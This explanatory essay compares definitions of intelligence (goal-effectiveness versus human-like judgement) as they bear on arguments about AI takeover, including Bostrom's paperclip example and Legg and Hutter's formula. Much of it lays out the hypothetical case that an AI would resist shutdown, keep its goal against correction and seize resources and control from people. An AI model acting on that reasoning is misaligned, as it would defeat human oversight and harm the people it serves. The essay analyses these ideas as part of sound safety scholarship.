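# Definitions of intelligence in arguments about AI takeover: effectiveness at achieving goals and human-like judgement

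## The takeover argument and the claim that an intelligent system would not take over

One objection to the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could seize control from humanity is that destroying or subjugating humanity to make paperclips would be stupid, so no superintelligence would do it. This objection depends on the meaning of "intelligent", which people use in at least two ways. It can mean effective at achieving goals, whatever they are. It can also mean something closer to good sense, which would stop a person from pursuing a trivial aim that caused terrible harm. People who call the paperclip-making machine stupid often mean that it lacks good sense, while most writers who warn of a takeover use "intelligent" to mean effective. Without a clear statement of the takeover argument, it is hard to judge how much the two sides would still disagree if each said which meaning it intended.

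### The paperclip story and its vocabulary

The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change this goal. Later in the paper, he described how this might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the system's goals, and the system ends up with paperclip manufacture as its top goal. It then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom attributes the mistake to the programmers, but retellings often begin with an owner who orders some paperclips from a machine, which makes the machine appear to have misread the order.

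The story is an extreme case of an AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. A system that left people alive but permanently unable to decide their own affairs would also have taken over.

Bostrom defined a superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He had explained in the 2003 paper that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is smart in only one narrow domain. In that paper's earlier wording of the definition, he listed "general wisdom" with scientific creativity and social skills among the fields where a superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains. He also expected that people could ask such a system to work out the real intention behind their requests. An objector can fairly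 cite these passages and ask how a system with superhuman wisdom would come to cover the Earth in paperclip factories.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else. For a chess program, playing good chess might be a final goal and getting more computing time an instrumental one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a series of blog posts that works through the book, notes that Bostrom seems never to define final goals, and reconstructs them as the goals that everything else the agent does is tailored to achieving. It also says that Bostrom, when answering critics, relies on the possibility that programmers could give a system final goals that stay the same over time and are strong enough to override everything else. Humans may have no such goals, and Bostrom himself wrote that people, with their competing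 drives and ideals, often have no identifiable top goal.

### How the takeover argument runs

Two general claims carry most of the argument. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and stated both.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means, roughly, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends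 a somewhat narrower version and states the thesis more briefly, as the claim that the final goals and intelligence levels of artificial agents are independent of each other.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom discusses five of them, and the paperclip maker can illustrate each:

- Survival. If the system is still running next year, it can make more paperclips next year. It therefore has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence.
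- Keeping its final goal. If someone rewrites the system to care about staplers, its future self will make staplers. Judged by the goal it has now, that is a loss.
- Better thinking. Improved reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions about how to make paperclips.
- Better technology. More efficient machinery gets more paperclips from the same steel.
- Resources. Steel, energy and computing power are all useful to a paperclip maker, and they would be equally useful to a system that counted grains of sand.

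A modest goal does not automatically remove the last of these reasons. Bostrom considers a system whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that all 32 meet the specification, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check the checks. Each round brings a smaller benefit, but if using resources has no downside for the system and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

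He also lists exceptions. For example, an agent may change its own goals to make a promise believable to others. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or that faces rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. So the thesis is about what many agents would probably do in many situations.

With these pieces in place, the takeover argument is short:

1. People may one day build a superintelligence.
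2. Its final goal could be almost anything (the orthogonality thesis), so its intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will care about human beings.
3. For a wide range of final goals, it will do better if it survives, keeps its goal and gathers resources (instrumental convergence).
4. Human beings can switch it off or change its goal, and they hold resources it could use. In some situations, then, it would achieve its goal more fully by removing human control.
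5. A superintelligence might well be able to overcome human resistance.
6. Therefore a superintelligence whose final goal leaves out human welfare might take over.

Bostrom illustrates the conclusion with a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation helps it calculate more digits. If it came to expect that it could calculate more digits in a world without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

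The two theses do not establish all of this on their own. Orthogonality is a claim about which agents are possible, and someone can accept it while believing that developers will in practice build systems with decent goals. Bostrom adds that a system which values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the thesis. The claim about overcoming resistance also needs separate support. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom called it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop, and said that it would "quite possibly" have no rival.

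### Where the argument came from

The worry is older than the two theses. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a 1951 lecture to a Manchester group called the '51 Society, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could become smarter by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He credited the idea to Samuel Butler, whose Victorian novel *Erewhon* imagined something similar. Turing reasoned from the machines' abilities, and the passage on their taking control does not depend on any particular goal.

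Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) brought goals into the argument. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival, if the rules for winning did not match the country's aims. He wrote that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into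 the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In the same article, Wiener also held that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, although slave-owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient. The problem in his bottle factory example is a machine that does exactly what its program specifies, while his remark about slavery concerns an intelligent servant who comes to dominate the master. Later writing about takeover discusses both problems, and they are easy to confuse.

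I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a reason to expect machines far beyond human ability. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

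The step from harmless goals to harmful behaviour comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He wrote that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarised the argument for self-protection by saying that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that very smart people kept disputing it.

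Bostrom kept the underlying idea but replaced the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people who fill in a tax return feel no urge to do so and are avoiding trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. His 2012 paper combined this account of means with the claim that goals and intelligence vary independently, and his 2014 book brought the combined argument to a wide readership.

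### Two standards for calling a system intelligent

People disagreed about what "intelligence" should mean in "artificial intelligence" long before the dispute about paperclips, and the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, opens with this disagreement. Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI into a two-by-two grid, according to whether they concern thinking or acting and whether they compare a machine with human beings or with an ideal called rationality.

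| | Human-like | Rational |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The machine makes decisions, solves problems and learns in the way people do | The machine reasons correctly |
| Acting | The machine does things that take intelligence when people do them | The machine acts so as to get the best result it can, given what it knows |

*Artificial Intelligence*, a university slide deck that reproduces the grid, describes the right-hand column as a comparison with an ideal reasoner. Russell and Norvig add that they mean only that human decisions are not always mathematically perfect, not that people are irrational in the sense of deranged. Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, belongs in the human-like column and the acting row.

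In the takeover argument, intelligence means acting rationally, in the sense of being able to achieve goals across many situations, whatever the goals are. This ability can be called instrumental effectiveness. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have turned a notion of this kind into a mathematical measure. A system's goals don't have to be sensible for it to count as intelligent in this sense, so a system that is very effective at pursuing paperclips would score well.

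The other notion is human-like judgement, meaning the abilities people expect of a sensible person. These include common sense, understanding what others mean, weighing several goals against each other, and considering whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. This notion fits the human-like column only loosely, because it sets a standard that many people fall short of. People who call the paperclip maker stupid are judging it against that standard, not against the average person. A machine that faithfully copied real people would also copy their blunders and obsessions. Human-like judgement is therefore also an ideal, but a different one from getting the best result for a given goal.

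### Three versions of the objection

"That would be stupid" can express several complaints about the paperclip maker, and a reply to one may leave the others untouched.

One version of the objection is that the system must have misunderstood its instructions. Someone who asks for paperclips wants a reasonable number, at a reasonable cost, with everyone still alive, and any competent employee would know this without being told. A system that turned the planet into paperclips would have failed to understand the request, but a superintelligence is by definition better at understanding than people are. The psychologist Steven Pinker is a well-known proponent of this version. It disputes the start of the takeover story by denying that so capable a system would end up pursuing something its makers plainly did not mean.

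Someone who grants that the system understood everyone perfectly can still object that it failed to reflect on its goal. It knew that its makers wanted something else and knew what paperclips are for, but it never considered whether making them was worth the loss of a planet. Sensible people do consider such questions, and they sometimes realize that an aim they have pursued for years is pointless and give it up. On this view, a mind that could examine everything except its final goal would have a large gap in its intelligence, and a superintelligence would have no such gap. The objection challenges the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not keep certain final goals. Reflection on goals is an important part of the criticism made by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the case for takeover risk uses two meanings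 of "intelligence".

One can also leave comprehension and reflection aside and argue that the system chose badly, judged only by the goal it actually has. Suppose its only goal is to make paperclips. A war against humanity might end with its destruction, and it would then make no more. People already run mines, steelworks and power stations, and a system that traded with them might get plenty of wire at little risk. If so, attempting a takeover would be poor planning, and a better planner would not attempt one. This argument doesn't rely on common sense or on the worth of goals, so someone who uses "intelligence" exactly as Bostrom does can make it. People who make it accept that survival and resources are useful to the paperclip maker, but dispute whether taking control from humanity is a good way to get them.

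## Intelligence as effectiveness at achieving goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Most people who argue that AI could take over rely on some version of this definition. Legg and Hutter arrived at it by looking for what definitions from psychologists and other experts had in common. They then turned it into a formula, which makes it possible to check exactly what the definition includes and leaves out.

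### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that the agent understands language, so it has to learn its goal from the rewards, as a dog does in training.

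An agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
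- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ_μ means that the products are added up over all environments of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
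- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. Both rules fit the given numbers, but 10 is considered the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler.

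A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The switching game gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none at first and a larger one on the way down, so an agent has to look ahead to do well. The third environment is chess, which in reality would need a program much longer than 7 bits. The two agents are a perfect chess program that can do nothing else and a simple learner that can't play chess.

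| Environment | Complexity | Weight | V for the chess program | V for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Slide game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chess | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 1/128 (about 0.008) | 14/128 (about 0.109) |

The learner scores 14 times as high, although it would lose every game of chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

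No term in the sum depends on what the reward is for. Suppose each switch in the switching game packs a box of medicine for a hospital. Now suppose each switch burns a box instead, while the agent's observations and rewards stay the same. The complexity and the expected reward do not change, so the learner still scores 14/128. An agent that refused to burn medicine would score lower, because it would collect less reward.

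The formula describes an agent that pursues whatever its current environment rewards, so it is less suited to a system with a fixed final goal. A paperclip maker might ignore any reward that did not lead to more paperclips, and it would then get a low score however capable it was. Rating its ability requires treating the number of paperclips as the reward and varying the rest of the situation, such as the materials and the obstacles. The one-sentence definition allows this reading, which is the one that matters for the takeover argument.

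The score also depends on expected success rather than the outcome of a single occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes. In the 13th round, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the most intelligent choice, given what the player knew, and attribute the dim player's survival to "dumb luck".

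### Other ways to state the definition

In the 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI takeover, proposed a way to measure how effectively a system has pursued a goal on a given occasion. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one the system brought about. Dividing this count by the total number of possible outcomes gives the chance of doing at least as well at random. The score, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the score is 10 bits.

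Suppose a system's goal is to have as many of ten switches on as possible. Each switch can be on or off, so there are 1,024 settings. If the system gets all ten on, it scores 10 bits. If it gets nine on, 11 settings are at least as good (ten with nine on and one with all ten), so it scores log₂(1024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

Using this score requires knowing what the system prefers, and anyone can make a result look impressive by claiming that the system wanted exactly that. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that attributing preferences to a system help predict what happens next. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads doesn't help predict the next flip.

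A task can count for many bits of optimisation power and still be easy in the ordinary sense. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader compared two tasks that both require an output of 10 million bits. The first is to produce a string in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code are enough. The second is to produce a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who can see the pattern, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone testing random strings. He concluded that what impresses people is more complicated than optimisation power.

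Another comment gives the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads the next time someone flips it. Half of the possibilities already satisfy the goal, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit of optimisation power, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Optimisation power measures how small a target the system hit, not how much disruption it caused along the way. A takeover in pursuit of an easy goal could therefore transform the world and still add almost nothing to the score.

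Other writers give the definition in words. Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, abilities that make a system effective whatever its final goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Because these objectives can differ, a machine can be intelligent without being beneficial.

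Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divide intelligence into prediction (working out what one will observe before observing it) and steering (finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome). A driver predicts when the lights ahead will change and steers towards the airport. This division helps to explain the orthogonality thesis. As two drivers get better at prediction, they will increasingly agree about when the lights will change, because there is a correct answer, but they can both become excellent at steering and still drive to different places. Someone who thinks that great intelligence would rule out the goal of making paperclips has to explain why better prediction or steering would change a system's goal.

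### Why AI researchers define intelligence this way

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body on a single scale, which tests designed for people cannot do. An IQ score compares a person with other people. The tests also rest on the assumption that whoever answers the questions can do other things too. Legg and Hutter note that a collection of special-purpose programs, one for number series and another for verbal analogies, might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. Turing's imitation game has a similar fault, since to pass for a person, a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge took a real person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

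A definition based on goals doesn't depend on human psychology in this way. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up to his post on optimisation power, Yudkowsky looked through 71 definitions that Legg had collected and complained that the ones from dictionaries and psychologists were "mere black boxes containing human parts". An engineer told that intelligence is the capacity for abstract thought or good judgement still has to find out what those are before building or testing for them, whereas success at a goal is easier to check from the outside.

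The definition also captures what determines a system's effects on the world. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who adopted it for their discussion of superintelligence, noted that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and gave chess programs as a small-scale example. Similarly, Legg and Hutter care whether a system has understanding only if it affects what the system can achieve, in which case their measure already covers it. They would also count common sense only through its effect on performance. An agent without it would do badly in many environments and therefore score low.

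People who doubt the takeover argument often accept this kind of definition. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller describes intelligent behaviour as "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals", and Steven Pinker also defines intelligence by the attainment of goals. So the disagreement can't be explained simply by one side being unfamiliar with the other's definition.

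### How much the score depends on the choice of weights

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter admit this and reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but people still test for many of them, and they know from the definition what they are testing for. Similarly, one could estimate an agent's score by running it in a large sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical approximation of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

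A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the choice of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) varies with the machine. Switching to another machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is small relative to the length of a long program, but it can change the weights enormously, since ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. In the toy example, suppose that another machine has a very short program for chess and a long one for the switching game, so that their weights are swapped. The chess program now scores 1/8, or 0.125, and the learner only about 0.021, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

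In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In one environment they constructed, one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward forever. A legitimate set of weights gives this environment 0.999 of the total. Under those weights, any agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999 and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else either of them can do. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that never does anything, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine, but can score close to the minimum when they use different ones. Leike and Hutter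 called the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in their 2007 paper that changing the reference machine can alter the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure would be biased without restrictions on which machines were allowed. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. Some critics also reject the reason for having such weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

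Leike and Hutter showed that weights also can't be avoided by calling one agent more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any agent, some computable environment gives full reward for acting exactly as that agent does and less reward for acting differently. No agent, therefore, does at least as well in every computable environment as another agent that acts differently.

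People who compare the intelligence of two systems must therefore first decide which situations count. The situations that matter for the takeover argument are ones that can arise in the actual world, such as running a business, designing a machine, persuading a committee or breaking into a computer network. Bostrom makes a choice of this kind when he refers to "domains of interest" in his definition of superintelligence. The takeover argument doesn't need the formula to supply a neutral number for how intelligent a system is, which it can't do. The argument depends on the claim that some system could be much better than people at getting results in a wide range of real situations.

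### Ability and resources

Success at a goal can come from money, authority or hardware as well as from cleverness. Readers raised this as soon as Yudkowsky published his post. One asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely results. Another imagined someone giving the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer with sensors but no way to act on the world would score zero if intelligence were measured by effectiveness.

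Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with the raw number of bits of optimization. By this definition, an intelligent system must do well in many areas without using too many resources. A village idiot with a large bank account does badly on efficiency if the money counts as a resource.

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource for an agent only if the agent could have used it for something else it wanted. Dividing by resources therefore makes sense for an intermediate goal, such as getting steel, because money spent on steel can't be spent on anything else. It doesn't make sense for everything the agent ultimately wants, because the agent has nothing else to save the resources for. If the reader is right, a system that cares only about paperclips wastes nothing by turning the Earth into them,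 unless it could have made more some other way, although many people feel that this would be an absurd waste.

Legg and Hutter deal with part of the problem by giving every agent the same environments. A bank account is part of the environment, so no agent starts out richer than another. They deliberately do not adjust for computing power. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent than a person because its brain is smaller. They even accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in a wide range of environments.

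Ability is hard to separate from resources in real systems. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that gets many people to cooperate, rather than from brilliant scheming. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. This weakens any direct inference from high intelligence to the ability to take over. A successful takeover would also be weaker evidence of an AI's intelligence if people had already put it in charge of power grids and armed forces, since much of its success would come from the control they had given it.

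### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that unlimited training or built-in knowledge can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has almost no ability to cope with new ones. He regards skill as a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start (priors), how much practice it had (experience) and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones (generalisation difficulty). If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

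Chollet's definition is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it first appears. An agent in their framework also has to learn what each environment rewards, and they remark that their measure captures how quickly the agent learns from data. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet discounts ability that the designers built in. He also thinks that general AI should be compared with human beings and should start from similar basic knowledge, while Legg and Hutter tried to keep human beings out of the definition.

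Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the idea into practice with puzzles that people find easy and that a machine can't solve by recalling its training data. The 2019 and 2025 versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use static puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, got about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, and the winner of the 2025 contest got 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These contests limited the hardware. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes runs of at most twelve hours on four graphics processors without internet access, so the scores are weak evidence of what the largest commercial models could do.

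ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small interactive worlds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities the new format requires, and expresses the hope that the format's scoring will allow a formal comparison of how efficiently humans and machines use their actions.

The rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores from about 20% to 53.5% in four years could mean that AI systems have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or only that they have become good at this type of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, says that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's may be so tight that the test measures only skill at one class of puzzles. A high score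 on an ARC-AGI test is therefore weaker evidence of general learning ability than Chollet's definition alone would suggest.

His definition would change some judgements about takeover, but intelligence would still not require good sense. A system that overcame human resistance with a routine it had practised millions of times would show skill but little intelligence, while one that had never faced such a conflict and quickly worked out how to win would show a lot of intelligence. Whether winning was worthwhile doesn't affect either judgement. The "goal acquisition" in ARC-AGI-3 likewise means finding out what a game's designers count as success, which a player can do perfectly without considering whether that goal is worthwhile.

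### How a takeover counts under this definition

If intelligence means effectiveness at achieving goals, then whether a takeover was intelligent depends on what the system was trying to achieve. Taking control would count in favour of a paperclip maker's intelligence if doing so could be expected to produce more paperclips than any other option. A takeover attempt would count against its intelligence if it was likely to get the system destroyed or to wreck the mines and factories it needed. The same act could be stupid for a system with a different goal. An AI whose final goal was that people should govern themselves would defeat that goal by taking over, however skilfully it did so.

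As in the game with the gunman, the judgement depends on what the system had reason to expect, because luck can make a good plan fail or a reckless one succeed. Whether taking over would be a good plan for a paperclip maker depends on facts about the world that the definition does not cover.

The deaths of billions of people, or the horror of programmers who had wanted something else, would lower the system's score only if they got in the way of its goal. So someone who calls a successful paperclip maker stupid, because no intelligent being would cause those deaths for paperclips, must be using "intelligent" in another sense.

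## Intelligence as human-like judgement

Human-like judgement has several parts, but no formula like the one Legg and Hutter gave for effectiveness. Some of these parts would be as useful for making paperclips as for nursing, while others would give an AI that makes paperclips a reason to stop. Whether an intelligent system could take over to make paperclips depends on which of these parts intelligence requires.

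### The parts of judgement

The most basic part of human-like judgement is everyday knowledge of how the world works. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 1959 that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport and has a car outside, and the program should conclude that he can walk to the car and drive. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a polyester shirt would make a salad, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Everyday knowledge also includes what an action leaves unchanged. AI researchers found this surprisingly hard to write down, a difficulty they call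 the frame problem. Such knowledge helps with almost any goal, so even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would make fewer without it.

Judgement also includes grasping what a speaker means. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" usually wants the salt. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When something she typed produced an error, she could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what she had intended, which it did surprisingly often. The machine had to guess what she meant and then do it, but a machine could do the first without the second. Doing what she meant serves her goals in particular, while guessing correctly helps with any goal that involves people, including deceiving them.

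Sensible people weigh several goals against each other. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2026) gives the example of Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She explains to them why they should compromise now to protect their relationship in the long run. Money and affection have no common unit, so she can't just add them up. A system with a single final goal also has to make trade-offs. A paperclip maker must decide how much steel to turn into paperclips now and how much to put into machinery that will make more later. But however good it is at trade-offs, it won't treat the welfare of the people who live next to its mine as important in itself unless it cares about them.

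Finally, sensible people reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing. A shopkeeper who has spent months attracting more visitors may give up the effort when she notices that they buy nothing. She has judged an instrumental goal by her final goal of earning a living. A paperclip maker would do the same when it closed an unproductive mine. Reflecting on a final goal requires some other standard. The shopkeeper might decide that earning a living matters less than the friends she has neglected, but she already cares about her friends. A paperclip maker would need something besides paperclips to judge paperclips by, or a reason to stop that applies to every rational being whatever it wants. Hume and Kant disagreed about whether such reasons exist.

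Everyday knowledge is purely an ability. The other parts of judgement mix abilities with concerns that already favour some goals over others.

| Part of judgement | What helps with almost any goal | What already favours some goals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Knowing what will happen if one does something | Nothing |
| Grasp of what a speaker means | Working out what people want | Wanting to do it |
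| Weighing of several goals | Making trade-offs between different means and between now and later | Caring about other people's interests for their own sake |
| Reflection on goals | Dropping an instrumental goal that no longer serves the final one | Dropping a final goal because it is trivial or cruel |

The abilities in the middle column also count towards instrumental effectiveness, because a system that was very good at getting results in the real world would need most of them. Someone who argues that a superintelligence would refuse to cover the Earth in paperclip factories, even if that were the best way to make paperclips, also needs a definition of intelligence that includes at least one of the concerns in the right-hand column.

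### Mitchell's argument that the parts belong together

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Mitchell wrote that a machine's common sense, values and social judgement would temper its pursuit of its objectives, and that without these "general intelligence cannot exist". She was replying to Stuart Russell, who had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and concludes that it should reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that writers such as Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine that is far better than any person at "general wisdom and social skills" yet lacks common sense.

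One reason she gave was that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She argued that a generally intelligent machine's objectives would likewise develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society and culture, rather than come from a programmer. She also suspected that emotions and "irrational" biases, often regarded as defects, help make human intelligence general, because it evolved largely to let people live in groups.

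Her last reason comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. A person's neurons perform elaborate calculations, but the person can't use them to add up a grocery bill. Similarly, Mitchell argued, a thinking machine might have no access to the fast arithmetic of its own circuits. She therefore doubted that a machine could combine the flexibility of human thought with the speed and precision of a computer. Her wider view was that general intelligence is inseparable from these apparent shortcomings, though she admitted, "I can't prove it".

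Hofstadter's point does little to rule out a takeover. A thinking machine that was slow at arithmetic could still use a calculator, as people do, and its slowness would not make it care about anyone.

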